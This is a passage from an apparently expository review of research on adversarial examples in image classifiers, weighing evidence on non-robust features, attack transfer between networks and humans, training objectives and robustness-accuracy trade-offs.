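Perturbation size alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, yet the true-label score was lower than at lengths of either 0.5 or 2.5. In the theory, larger perturbations should be easier to learn from, but Nakkiran's Euclidean perturbations were five times as long as those of Ilyas and colleagues and gave a lower score. The experiments also used different networks and numbers of attack steps, so the effect of size alone is unclear.

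The length of training may also matter. Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of training because they had no valid way to choose an earlier stopping point. Images held back from a relabelled set are mislabelled like the rest, so accuracy on them doesn't indicate how well the network classifies clean photographs.

The preference also depends on the dataset. On MNIST with a per-pixel limit, Kumano and colleagues' networks scored 89.1% when the target labels were random, but only 10.3% when the labels followed a fixed rule. The first score suggests that the perturbations contained plenty of information about the digits, though some of it may have been leakage. With fixed-rule labels, the networks evidently relied much more on the visible digits, so a low score in that setting doesn't by itself show that the perturbations lack useful features.

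Nakkiran points out that the preference for perturbations could let an attacker sabotage training without changing any labels. The attacker would perturb every photograph towards the next class but keep its correct label. This is the permuted-label experiment with every label moved back by one, so the trained network's answers would move back by one too. Based on the figures from Ilyas and colleagues, the network would label clean photographs as the previous class 43.7% of the time, calling cats "birds" and dogs "deer". With Nakkiran's per-pixel perturbations, it would choose the previous class only 23.7% of the time and the correct class 40.4% of the time.

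## What transfer between models can and cannot show

An adversarial image made for one network often fools another that was trained separately. This looks like good evidence for non-robust features. The argument is that both networks must respond to the same pattern, and that they must have learned it from the data they had in common. Since training rewards only correct classification, the pattern must also predict the class.

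Ilyas and colleagues claim only that shared non-robust features can lead to transfer. To infer non-robust features from transfer, we would also have to rule out other things that two networks might share, such as how they pack features together, their training images, or their training objective.

### Transfer and learning from relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the link between transfer and useful features with five network architectures. They trained a network of each architecture on the permuted-label set, made by attacking a ResNet-50, and measured how well it classified clean photographs. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the permuted-label set were also fooled more often.

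This is better evidence than transfer alone, because a network can classify clean photographs correctly only if it has learned something predictive. But five architectures is a small sample, and resemblance to the ResNet-50 could raise both measurements for separate reasons. Each perturbation might contain a useful pattern and also exploit a quirk of the ResNet-50. An architecture that processes images similarly might learn the useful pattern more easily and also be more likely to share the quirk. Both measurements would then rise together even if the quirk alone caused the misclassifications.

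Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations fall on the same trend line. This adds little evidence, because his attack selects against shared quirks as well as shared features. Perturbations that fool many networks, but do not help a new network trained on them to classify real photographs, would be much harder for Ilyas and colleagues to explain.

### Shared interference

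Stevinson and colleagues showed that attacks can transfer because two networks arrange their features in the same way. The best attack on their toy classifier, as shown earlier, is proportional to Uᵀ(wₜ − wₛ), where U maps inputs to hidden numbers and the w are class directions. Suppose a second network has the same arrangement, but rotated. It uses QU and Qw instead of U and w, where Q is a rotation, so QᵀQ = I. Its best attack is proportional to

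(QU)ᵀ(Qwₜ − Qwₛ) = UᵀQᵀQ(wₜ − wₛ) = Uᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

This is the same attack as before, so a perturbation made for one network is also the best one for the other.

To vary how similar the arrangements were, Stevinson and colleagues changed which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. They then compared 45 pairs of networks under each condition, with the networks in a pair differing only in their random seed:

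| Training data | Arrangement of the classes | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | Differs freely between seeds | 5% |
| Classes in pairs that are active together | Paired classes at right angles, the rest free | 33% |
| Classes in a ring, with neighbours often active together | Nearly the same for every seed, apart from rotation | 98% |

The correct class was always the one whose inputs had the largest total, so the same inputs were useful to every network. But attacks hardly transferred when the arrangements differed. Networks can therefore rely on the same useful features and still have different weaknesses.

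Two details of the experiment limit this conclusion. First, Stevinson and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it changed the correct class, so they excluded perturbations that worked by adding enough real evidence for the target. Second, changing the correlations also changes the inputs under attack. If neighbouring classes are often active together, their totals may be closer, which would make inputs easier to flip in any network.

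The similar arrangements came from the data, as the transfer argument requires. But they reflected which inputs occur together, and the attack exploited a side effect of how the networks stored that information. Stevinson and colleagues expect such attacks to activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. If so, a perturbation can transfer without containing any pattern that the networks use on clean images.

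Stevinson and colleagues compared vision transformers trained from different seeds. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the overlaps between class directions correlated between seeds at 0.80 to 0.99, depending on the width of the bottleneck. Classes that look alike tended to have closer directions. For example, "cat" was nearer to "dog" than to most other classes. This makes shared interference a plausible cause of transfer between real classifiers, but we can't tell from similar overlaps how much of the transfer it causes.

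With photographs, it is also hard to tell shared interference from shared useful features, because an attack that exploits interference to get an image classified as a dog may add something that real dogs have.

### Shared training images

Researchers often train the networks they compare on the same images, so the networks can share mistakes about those images. In Nakkiran's task with black and white squares, for example, two networks might both memorise the same mislabelled white square. An attacker who copies that square's noise onto another white square would then fool both networks, although the noise has nothing to do with the true colour.

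A network trained on different squares would not have memorised that one, so it would not be especially likely to call it black. Training the networks on separate samples is therefore a useful control. In 2013, some of Szegedy and colleagues' attacks transferred between networks trained this way, so memorising the same images can't explain all transfer.

The control does not rule out artefacts of data collection, such as traces of the same cameras in both samples. Testing for these would require networks trained on datasets that different people collected in different ways.

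### Shared training objectives

Li and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between networks trained with different objectives. They attacked classifiers built on their supervised, contrastive, masked-image and diffusion encoders and tried each set of attacked images on the other classifiers.

Attacks transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures (a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network). They transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even between the supervised and contrastive encoders, which were both ResNets. Li and colleagues conclude that the objective affects transfer much more than the architecture does, and that adversarial examples exploit shortcuts specific to one objective.

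The comparison between supervised and contrastive learning supports this best. The masked-image encoder was a vision transformer and the diffusion encoder was a U-Net (a network that shrinks an image and then expands it again), so their architectures changed along with the objective. Both also process images with some randomness, which may have weakened the attacks. Even the contrastive encoder differed from the supervised one in more than its loss, because contrastive learning usually alters its training images more heavily. Cropping and recolouring could train a network to ignore a faint pattern that predicts the class.

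In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether attacking one loss also raises another loss in the same network. They took one supervised and one contrastive ResNet-18 and measured both the classification loss and the contrastive loss on each. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other. Poor transfer between attacks on different losses therefore doesn't prove that two networks have learned different patterns, because it also happens within a single network.

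They then changed the contrastive attack in stages to see what limited its effect on classification. Contrastive training normally alters each image at random and passes the encoder's output through a small extra network called a projector. Li and colleagues removed both from the attack, and then replaced the contrastive loss with a simpler aim, which was to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original image. These were the effects on classification accuracy on CIFAR-10:

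| What the attack tries to increase | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.5% |
| Contrastive loss, with random alterations and projector | 70.3% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 59.8% |
| Distance from the original image's representation | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

Removing either the random alterations or the projector alone made almost no difference. The distance attack does not use classes or labels, yet it reduced accuracy by more than half. Li and colleagues therefore accept that the distinction between objectives is not absolute.

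The poor transfer between encoders is harder to dismiss, because Li and colleagues attacked the classification loss in all of those tests. It suggests that supervised networks share weaknesses that contrastive networks mostly lack. But the patterns behind those weaknesses might still be present in the photographs and predict the class.

### People as a further model

People didn't learn to see from ImageNet, and their brains differ from image classifiers in structure and training. If perturbations made for networks also mislead people, then shared training images, architectures and objectives can't be the only causes of transfer.

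Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the outer parts of the image roughly as the eye does. Participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture.

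In an initial check, the perturbations fooled two networks that had played no part in the attack between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers. People were affected much less consistently. Their accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and class pair. There were three class pairs, and most people saw more than one.

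Another condition tested whether the perturbation pushed people towards a particular class or just made the image harder to recognise. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs, although the bias was not significant among slower answers.

Elsayed and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, or up to 40 when neither answer choice was correct. These limits are at least eight times the common limit of 4/255, and people could see the changes. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original class.

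*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems by using smaller changes and giving people unlimited time to look. (It also reports a brief-viewing experiment, but the participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues exactly, so it probably uses the same data.) In three new experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants saw two slightly different versions of a photograph and chose which looked more like a named class. The limit on the change ranged from 2 to 16 steps.

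| Choice between two versions of an image | 95% confidence interval for the bias beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Perturbed towards its own class, or away from it | 3 to 5 percentage points |
| Perturbed towards another class, or with the same perturbation reversed left to right | 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Perturbed towards one wrong class, or towards a different wrong class | 5 to 7 percentage points |

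The bias grew with the size of the change and appeared for every class tested. In the last comparison, both images had been attacked, so loss of image quality alone would not explain why people tended to choose the version aimed at the named class.

The effect on people is reliable but small. They chose the image corresponding to the attacker's class only slightly more often than they would by guessing, whereas a network usually gives that class. People may be responding to a minor part of the perturbation, while the networks respond mainly to something else. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations disrupted edges and changed textures, which suggests that people may be detecting a weakened version of an ordinary visible feature.

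If so, the human results support the idea that faint robust features leak into adversarial perturbations. They would be weaker evidence for predictive patterns that mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues usually describe non-robust features this way, but their formal definition also includes fragile patterns that people can faintly see.

Transfer also depends on the choice of attack. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that fooled ten networks at once, which favours patterns that many systems share, while Nakkiran's attack favours patterns that few share. Neither experiment measures how much of an ordinary PGD perturbation consists of shared patterns.

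Other experiments have used images with more obvious changes, or images that are not photographs of anything. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone included patterns like television static, and people could still anticipate the networks' labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues disputed how much this shows. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied greatly from image to image, and fell almost to chance when they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options. People seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing two versions of the same photograph, but they also rely on forced choices.

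### Separating the explanations

An attack that fails to transfer is as hard to interpret as one that succeeds, because it can fail even when both networks respond to a feature it changes. Suppose two networks each change their answer when a perturbation adds at least 4 units of evidence for the target class. A perturbation adds 2 units through a feature that both networks use, and 3 more through a quirk of the first network. The first network receives 5 units and changes its answer, while the second receives 2 and does not.

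The table sets out what each explanation implies, and which experiments could help to separate it from the others:

| What the networks may share | If the attack transfers | If it does not transfer | Useful control | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A predictive pattern | Both networks respond to something that also predicts the class on clean images | One network may not use the pattern enough, or the attack may depend on a quirk | Train new networks on the perturbed images with permuted labels, and test them on clean images | Ilyas and colleagues, with five architectures |
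| Interference | The networks arrange their features in similar ways, and the perturbation need not predict anything | The arrangements may differ even if the useful features are the same | Change the arrangement while keeping the useful features the same | Stevinson and colleagues, in a toy classifier |
| Quirks of the training set | The networks may have memorised the same images or errors | They may have trained on different images, or fitted the same ones differently | Train on separate samples, or on separately made collections | Szegedy and colleagues, with separate samples |
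| A training objective | The objective may lead networks to rely on the same patterns | Another objective may ignore a pattern that is still predictive | Change the objective while keeping the images and architecture the same | Li and colleagues, most nearly with supervised and contrastive ResNets |

These explanations can overlap, since a useful pattern may affect how networks arrange their features, and the objective affects which useful patterns they learn. Each control leaves some explanations open. Two networks trained on separate samples with the same objective could still share useful features, interference or both. The permuted-label experiment detects useful patterns in the perturbations but doesn't show that those patterns caused the transfer.

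A stronger test would combine the controls. Researchers could train networks on separate samples, measure how much a new network learns about clean images from each part of a perturbation, and then remove the useful parts. If attacks transferred much less afterwards, useful patterns would be the likely cause of the transfer. If they transferred about as often, interference or shared quirks would be more likely. It would be hard to remove the useful patterns without changing anything else.

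### Attacks on images and attacks on representations

Two networks may represent the same predictive pattern in completely different ways, even if both respond to it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this by comparing attacks that change the image with attacks that change a network's activations directly.

Their proof starts with a network that turns an image x into activations φ(x) and produces the output w · φ(x). They construct a second network with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The output is unchanged, because

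(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks compute the same function, so any change to the image has exactly the same effect on both.

Now suppose an attacker adds a vector δ to the activations instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which is generally different. If Q is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second network's output away from the attacker's goal as towards it, and the effect tends to be small when there are many dimensions. With H dimensions, the size of the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages about √(2/(πH)), or about 3.5% for 512 dimensions.

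The proof also limits what the toy experiments on interference can establish. Similar angles between feature directions can make attacks transfer, but they aren't necessary. Q could stretch the activation space instead of only rotating it, which would change the angles, and every attack on the image would still transfer as long as the readout compensated.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Attacks on the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that had not been used to create them. Attacks on the activations mostly failed to transfer, even when the researchers optimised them against several networks together. These attacks transferred best at the earliest layer tested, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

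The image attacks may not be a good test of non-robust features specifically. Gupta and colleagues allowed each value to change by between 0.25 and 1.0, which appears to be much more than the usual limit of 4/255, so some of the changes could have added visible features. The failure of the activation attacks doesn't show that the networks learned different features. Two networks could have the same features but assign them to neurons in a different order, so a vector copied from one to the other would change the wrong neurons.

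Gupta and colleagues' proof shows that transfer can't identify the units of a network's representation. Two networks can share every adversarial image and still have no feature directions in common. Transfer does show that the networks respond alike to certain changes in an image, but other evidence is needed to establish whether those changes predict the class and whether the networks rely on the same patterns in clean images.

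## Whether non-robust features help beyond the task they were learned on

The relabelling experiments show that non-robust features can predict labels for images much like the training images. Li and colleagues suspect that these features are useless for anything else, because a classifier can also learn from a meaningless pattern. For example, if someone adds a small mark to every training picture of a cat, the network will treat the mark as a sign of cats. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature, such as the ones people rely on, should work under many kinds of training.

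### Scoring a feature by its worst objective

In their framework a feature is a filter g that turns one image into another, for example by keeping only its edges. To score a filter under a learning paradigm T, they train an encoder on the filtered images and fit a linear classifier, called a probe, to the encoder's output. Call the resulting accuracy U(g, T). Some paradigms do worse than others even on ordinary photographs, so they divide by U(T), the accuracy that the same paradigm reaches with those:

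relative usefulness = U(g, T) / U(T)

A filter's final score is its lowest relative usefulness over supervised, contrastive, masked-image and diffusion training. As filters, Li and colleagues used the feature-matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, which gives robust images (D_R) when the matched activations come from a robust model and non-robust images (D_NR) when they come from a standard one. They tested CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes:

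| Images | Masked-image | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.691 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.074 |

The Tiny-ImageNet values in the last column differ from those in the paper. Li and colleagues report 0.672 and 0.134, but neither is the lowest value in its row. A later version of the paper repeats both numbers. If the individual scores are right, the gap between robust and non-robust features is wider than Li and colleagues claim.

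With supervised training alone, non-robust features do slightly better than robust ones on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues cite scores from Ilyas and colleagues of 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones. Those scores are accuracies, not ratios, and the second does not match the 87.68% that Ilyas and colleagues report for D_NR. Dividing the accuracies Ilyas and colleagues report by an ordinary network's accuracy of 95.25% gives 0.90 for robust features and 0.92 for non-robust ones, close to the supervised column above.

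Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that help with one training objective but carry little information for the others. The low scores are still some way above guessing. The contrastive encoder reached 78.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs in another experiment, so its relative score of 0.433 would mean about 34% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The masked-image encoder's score of 0.307 would equal guessing only if that encoder reached no more than 33% on ordinary photographs.

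### What else could lower the scores

Contrastive, masked-image and diffusion training do not use labels. Suppose an image in D_NR shows a dog but is labelled "ship", and contains a faint pattern that a standard classifier classifies as a ship. A masked-image encoder trained on many such images could learn a great deal about what dogs and ships look like, because the visible content is still there. But Li and colleagues then trained the probe on the same altered images, whose labels are unrelated to the visible content, so the probe could succeed only by using the faint patterns.

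A low score therefore shows only that the encoder didn't make the faint pattern easy to read. Li and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the encoder learned poor representations, which doesn't follow. Their written definition seems to call for a probe fitted to ordinary photographs, and the same encoders might have done well with one. That wouldn't have been a good test either, because much of the probe's accuracy would have come from the visible dogs and ships.

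Li and colleagues also put no limit on the changes when they made the robust images, but limited the changes to a Euclidean length of 0.5 when they made the non-robust ones. The robust images therefore visibly show their labelled class, while the non-robust ones show a different picture with a faint change added. This difference follows partly from what "non-robust" means, but a useful control would be to add robust features at the same low strength and see whether the self-supervised encoders pick those up. If they did not, faintness would explain the scores just as well as fragility does.

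Another concern is that the patterns came from a supervised classifier, so they were bound to suit supervised training. Li and colleagues checked this by extracting patterns from encoders trained in the other three ways. They started from random noise, and these are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%:

| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
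|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image encoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion encoder | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set of patterns worked best under the objective it came from, although the masked-image patterns did only slightly better there than under contrastive training. A supervised network learned little from the contrastive patterns. This supports the shortcut view better than the main experiment does, because no objective has a built-in advantage across the whole table. When Li and colleagues started from photographs instead of noise, some figures rose and others fell. The contrastive patterns, for example, gave 41.8% under contrastive training and 22.2% under supervised training.

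None of these tests used the permuted-label set, which is better evidence than D_NR that non-robust features are useful under supervised training.

### Whether a real feature must serve every objective

Even if the scores are accurate, a feature probably doesn't have to work under every objective to count as real. In the artificial dataset from the start, the label y shifts each of a hundred noisy numbers by 0.2y, and the sign of their average gives the right label 97.7% of the time. Suppose a network is instead trained to fill in one hidden number, as in masked-image modelling. Without any information about the label, the best prediction is 0, and the average squared error is 1.04 (0.2² from the shift and 1 from the noise). If the label is known for certain, the best prediction is 0.2y, and the error is still 1. The pattern that classifies with 97.7% accuracy reduces the error on this task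 by less than 4%, so this kind of training only weakly favours an encoder that keeps it.

The same can happen to features that everyone would call real. Li and colleagues list colour as a typical image feature. Contrastive training often recolours images at random, which teaches the encoder to ignore colour, but colour is still a good guide to whether a tomato is ripe. The worst score over several objectives also depends on which objectives are included, and adding another can lower it but never raise it.

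The comparison with backdoors is weak for a different reason. A backdoor mark predicts nothing in ordinary photographs, because someone added it to the training images. Networks trained on D_NR classify ordinary photographs well, so whatever they learned must also occur in those photographs.

The word "shortcut" fits these patterns in the sense that they are narrow, but they are not false, and they are not unique to supervised training. Li and colleagues attacked classifiers built on self-supervised encoders that had learned from ordinary photographs, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0.2% with the contrastive encoder, 2.3% with the masked-image encoder and 3.4% with the diffusion encoder. All of these classifiers respond to something fragile, though some of the fragility may come from the linear classifier on top, which is trained on labels.

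### How robust the robust images make a network

Li and colleagues also rechecked the claim that ordinary training on D_R makes a network fairly robust. Ilyas and colleagues had relied mainly on PGD, while Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including some that need no access to the network's internals. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that a large study found AutoAttack improved on the original robustness test of almost every defence.

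The two versions of the paper by Li and colleagues give very different results. In the NeurIPS version, a network trained on D_R kept 15.7% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, but only 3.65% under AutoAttack, and Li and colleagues concluded that D_R gives hardly any robustness. In the later version, the AutoAttack figure is 18.93%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD, and the abstract now applies "largely non-robust" only to self-supervised encoders.

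So for a supervised network, the original finding mostly holds. Changing only the training images makes the network more robust, but much less than adversarial training does. The network trained on D_R has 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack with a per-pixel limit of 4/255. That limit allows a larger change than it may seem to, since changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of 0.87. The training recipe also matters. When Li and colleagues trained on D_R, adding random flips and crops raised accuracy under AutoAttack at length 0.5 from 8.2% to 19.5%.

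Self-supervised encoders gained almost no robustness from training on D_R. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was between 0.2% and 2.7%, about the same as for encoders trained on ordinary photographs. This may be due more to how D_R is made than to robust features themselves. The procedure for making D_R breaks the link between fragile patterns and the labels, but it can leave traces of those patterns from the starting photograph in the images. A self-supervised objective doesn't use labels, so it doesn't push the encoder to discard these patterns.

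### Moving to other image collections

A less demanding test keeps supervised training and changes only the images and classes. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took standard and robust ImageNet classifiers and adapted them to twelve other collections. In the fixed-feature method they left the network as it was and trained only a linear classifier on its penultimate activations. In full fine-tuning they went on training all the weights. These are six of the twelve:

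| Collection | Fixed features, robust | Fixed features, standard | Fine-tuned, robust | Fine-tuned, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 60.1% | 89.2% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Cars | 51.4% | 44.5% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 44.2% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Food | 69.3% | 65.7% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Pets | 92.1% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

With fixed features, the robust models had higher average accuracy on all twelve collections. Their advantage averaged about 5 percentage points, but it was under a quarter of a point on three collections. Full fine-tuning reduced the average advantage to under one point, probably in part because a fine-tuned network can learn new features from the new images, including non-robust ones.

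The result is surprising because the robust models were much worse at ImageNet. For one architecture, the standard network scored 73.7% on ImageNet and the robust one 56.8%, but after adaptation to CIFAR-10 the standard one scored 96.1% and the robust one 97.3%. Salman and colleagues think accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately. When they compared only models trained with the same ε, those that were better at ImageNet also transferred better, and the correlation was stronger for robust models (R² of 0.97) than for standard ones (0.79).

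This suggests that some of what a standard network learns from ImageNet helps more on ImageNet than elsewhere, and non-robust features are the obvious candidate. But the best ε varied a great deal. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around ten times smaller for the other ten collections. At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 0.3 spread evenly alters each colour value by about a fifth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. A model trained to withstand changes this small may still use most of the features that would count as non-robust at the usual limits.

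Salman and colleagues attribute the variation to how fine the detail is that each task depends on. They imagine a task in which the classes differ only by δ in a single pixel. A model trained to ignore changes of size ε will miss this difference if ε is larger than δ, so tasks that depend on fine detail need a small ε. CIFAR images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so they lack fine detail when enlarged to ImageNet size. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 × 32 before enlarging them, the accuracy curves for the different datasets became much more alike. The large gains on CIFAR may therefore arise simply because enlarged images lack the detail that standard networks rely on, which would make non-robust features useless there.

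Adversarial training also changes the features that remain. For example, robust representations, unlike standard ones, keep enough information to reconstruct an image approximately. Salman and colleagues regard the reason robust models transfer better as an open problem, and I don't think their results can isolate the contribution of non-robust features.

### Shifted data

The images can also change while the task stays the same. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes shifts that introduce new kinds of object from shifts that show the same objects in another style or setting, such as sketches instead of photographs. Corruptions like blur and noise are milder changes, and robust models have done best on them, as in the medical-image experiments of Mouton and colleagues.

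There is a mathematical reason to expect this for random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, notes that a model robust to the worst perturbation of a given length is provably more robust to random noise too. An attacker moves the image straight towards the classifier's decision boundary, whereas noise spreads over all directions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, random noise of length L typically moves the image only about L/55 towards a flat boundary. Moving the boundary further away therefore protects against much longer noise vectors.

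No such argument covers a new style or a new hospital. Those changes are usually far larger than ε and don't resemble the perturbations used in training, which is why the review says that adversarial training helps with a wide range of shifts only "when tuned properly". In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained robust models on several types of image and tested them on an unseen type. The robustness carried over, and how well it did so had little to do with how similar the images were by a standard statistical measure. The study doesn't show whether the non-robust features that a standard model uses would also have carried over.

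There is a little evidence that non-robust features can help beyond the task they were learned on. Earlier researchers had found a linear relationship between a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, the newer test set made to imitate it. Ilyas and colleagues report that their networks trained on relabelled images did better on CIFAR-10.1 than this line predicts. If non-robust features were unusually sensitive to changes in how people collect images, these networks should have done worse than the line predicts. However, the shift between the two test sets is very mild, and the line comes from ordinary networks. Those are presumably much more accurate than the networks trained on relabelled images, which scored 44% and 63%, so the prediction involves a long extrapolation.

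Whether non-robust features help under a shift depends heavily on the kind of shift. They do badly when a corruption removes or overwrites fine detail, as their definition suggests. For changes of style or setting, there is too little evidence to say whether they help.

### The accuracy that non-robust features are worth

If adversarial training removed non-robust features and changed nothing else, the loss of accuracy on clean images would measure what those features are worth. RobustBench, the ranking that Croce and colleagues set up, allows a fairly current estimate for CIFAR-10. RobustBench tests robustness with AutoAttack at 8/255 per pixel value, and its top entry, as the ranking stood in April 2026, has 93.68% clean accuracy and keeps 73.71% under attack. The standard network in the same list has 94.78% and 0%. The table adds some other pairs for comparison:

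| Robust network | Standard accuracy | Robust model's clean accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top of the ranking | 94.8% | 93.7% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture as the standard network (2023) | 94.8% | 92.4% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues (length 0.5) | 95.3% | 90.8% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 94.8% | 87.1% | 7.6 |
| Tissue images (PathMNIST), Mouton and colleagues | 88.6% | 76.1% | 12.5 |
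| ImageNet, Salman and colleagues (length 3) | 73.7% | 56.8% | 16.9 |

On CIFAR-10 the gap is now about one point, which still means about a fifth more mistakes (6.3% of images instead of 5.2%). The ImageNet figure dates from 2020, and better training methods may well have narrowed that gap too. A larger gap on ImageNet also makes sense, because telling a thousand classes apart requires finer distinctions.

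The one-point gap probably understates the value of non-robust features. The top robust network was trained on 300 million synthetic images and was much larger than the standard network, which would presumably also improve with more data and a larger architecture.

The older accuracy gaps between robust and ordinary networks probably overstate the accuracy lost by giving up useful non-robust features. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, so a robust network trained on too few images also loses accuracy from the lack of data. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-28-10 networks that show the effect. One from 2021 used a million synthetic images and had 87.3% clean accuracy and 60.7% accuracy under attack. One from 2023 used 20 million and had 92.4% and 67.3%. The training methods also differed, but clean accuracy rose by five points while the network became more robust,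 so at least that much of the earlier loss was not necessary for robustness.

This is some evidence for the bug view, on which it should be possible to make networks robust without losing accuracy. But nobody has done this yet, even on CIFAR-10. An attacker can still change the top network's answer on about 20% of test images that it gets right when they are clean. The network has become less sensitive to fragile patterns but still uses them, so the gap is not a measure of the difference between a network with non-robust features and one without any.

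Even a perfect comparison would measure only what non-robust features add to robust ones. In the artificial dataset, adding the non-robust feature to the robust one raises accuracy by 8.8 points, from 90% to 98.8%, but the non-robust feature alone gives 97.7%. CIFAR-10 seems to be similar. A network trained on D_NR can classify most photographs, yet the best robust networks lose only about a point of accuracy. Much of the information that non-robust features provide on CIFAR-10 must also be available from features that are harder to attack.

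## Whether "non-robust" describes a feature or the way features are defined

If robust features carry much of the same information as non-robust ones, it matters how researchers divide that information into features. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the image as a feature, so when two functions carry the same information, one can be labelled robust and the other non-robust. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows how this happens for the simplest kind of feature, a weighted sum of pixel values.

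### A formula for weighted sums

Suppose the pixel values x have mean zero and the feature gives them weights a. Dividing by the standard deviation of a·x over the data scales the feature to variance one:

f(x) = a·x / ‖a‖_Σ, with ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If an attacker adds δ to the image, then

y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·(a·δ) / ‖a‖_Σ

The attacker controls only the last term and can push it down to −ε‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖\* is the dual norm of a, the largest value that a·δ can take when δ has size 1. The label makes no difference, because the attacker can always reverse the sign of δ. Averaging over the data gives Goh's formula:

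robust usefulness = E[ y·f(x) ] − ε·‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

The dual norm is the Euclidean length of a if ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the sum of the absolute values of the weights if ε limits the change to each pixel.

The subtracted term measures fragility and does not involve the labels. It is large when natural images vary little along the direction a, because even a small change is then large compared with that variation.

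Goh applied the formula to CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. His features were the principal directions of the data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. With a Euclidean limit, a principal direction's fragility is ε divided by the standard deviation of the images along it. When he plotted usefulness against robustness, the directions that captured fine detail were more fragile and less useful. No direction was both clearly useful and non-robust.

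### Pooling and mixing

He could still build such a feature from these directions, as an ensemble or a containment. An ensemble adds up many weak, fragile directions, with signs chosen so that each correlates positively with the right class. Suppose a hundred uncorrelated directions each have a standard deviation of 0.01 and a usefulness of 0.05. Their sum, scaled to variance one, has a usefulness of 0.5, because the signal grows a hundredfold and the standard deviation only tenfold. The sum is as fragile as each direction, since a perturbation with a Euclidean limit of ε = 0.05 can reduce the usefulness of either by 0.05/0.01 = 5.

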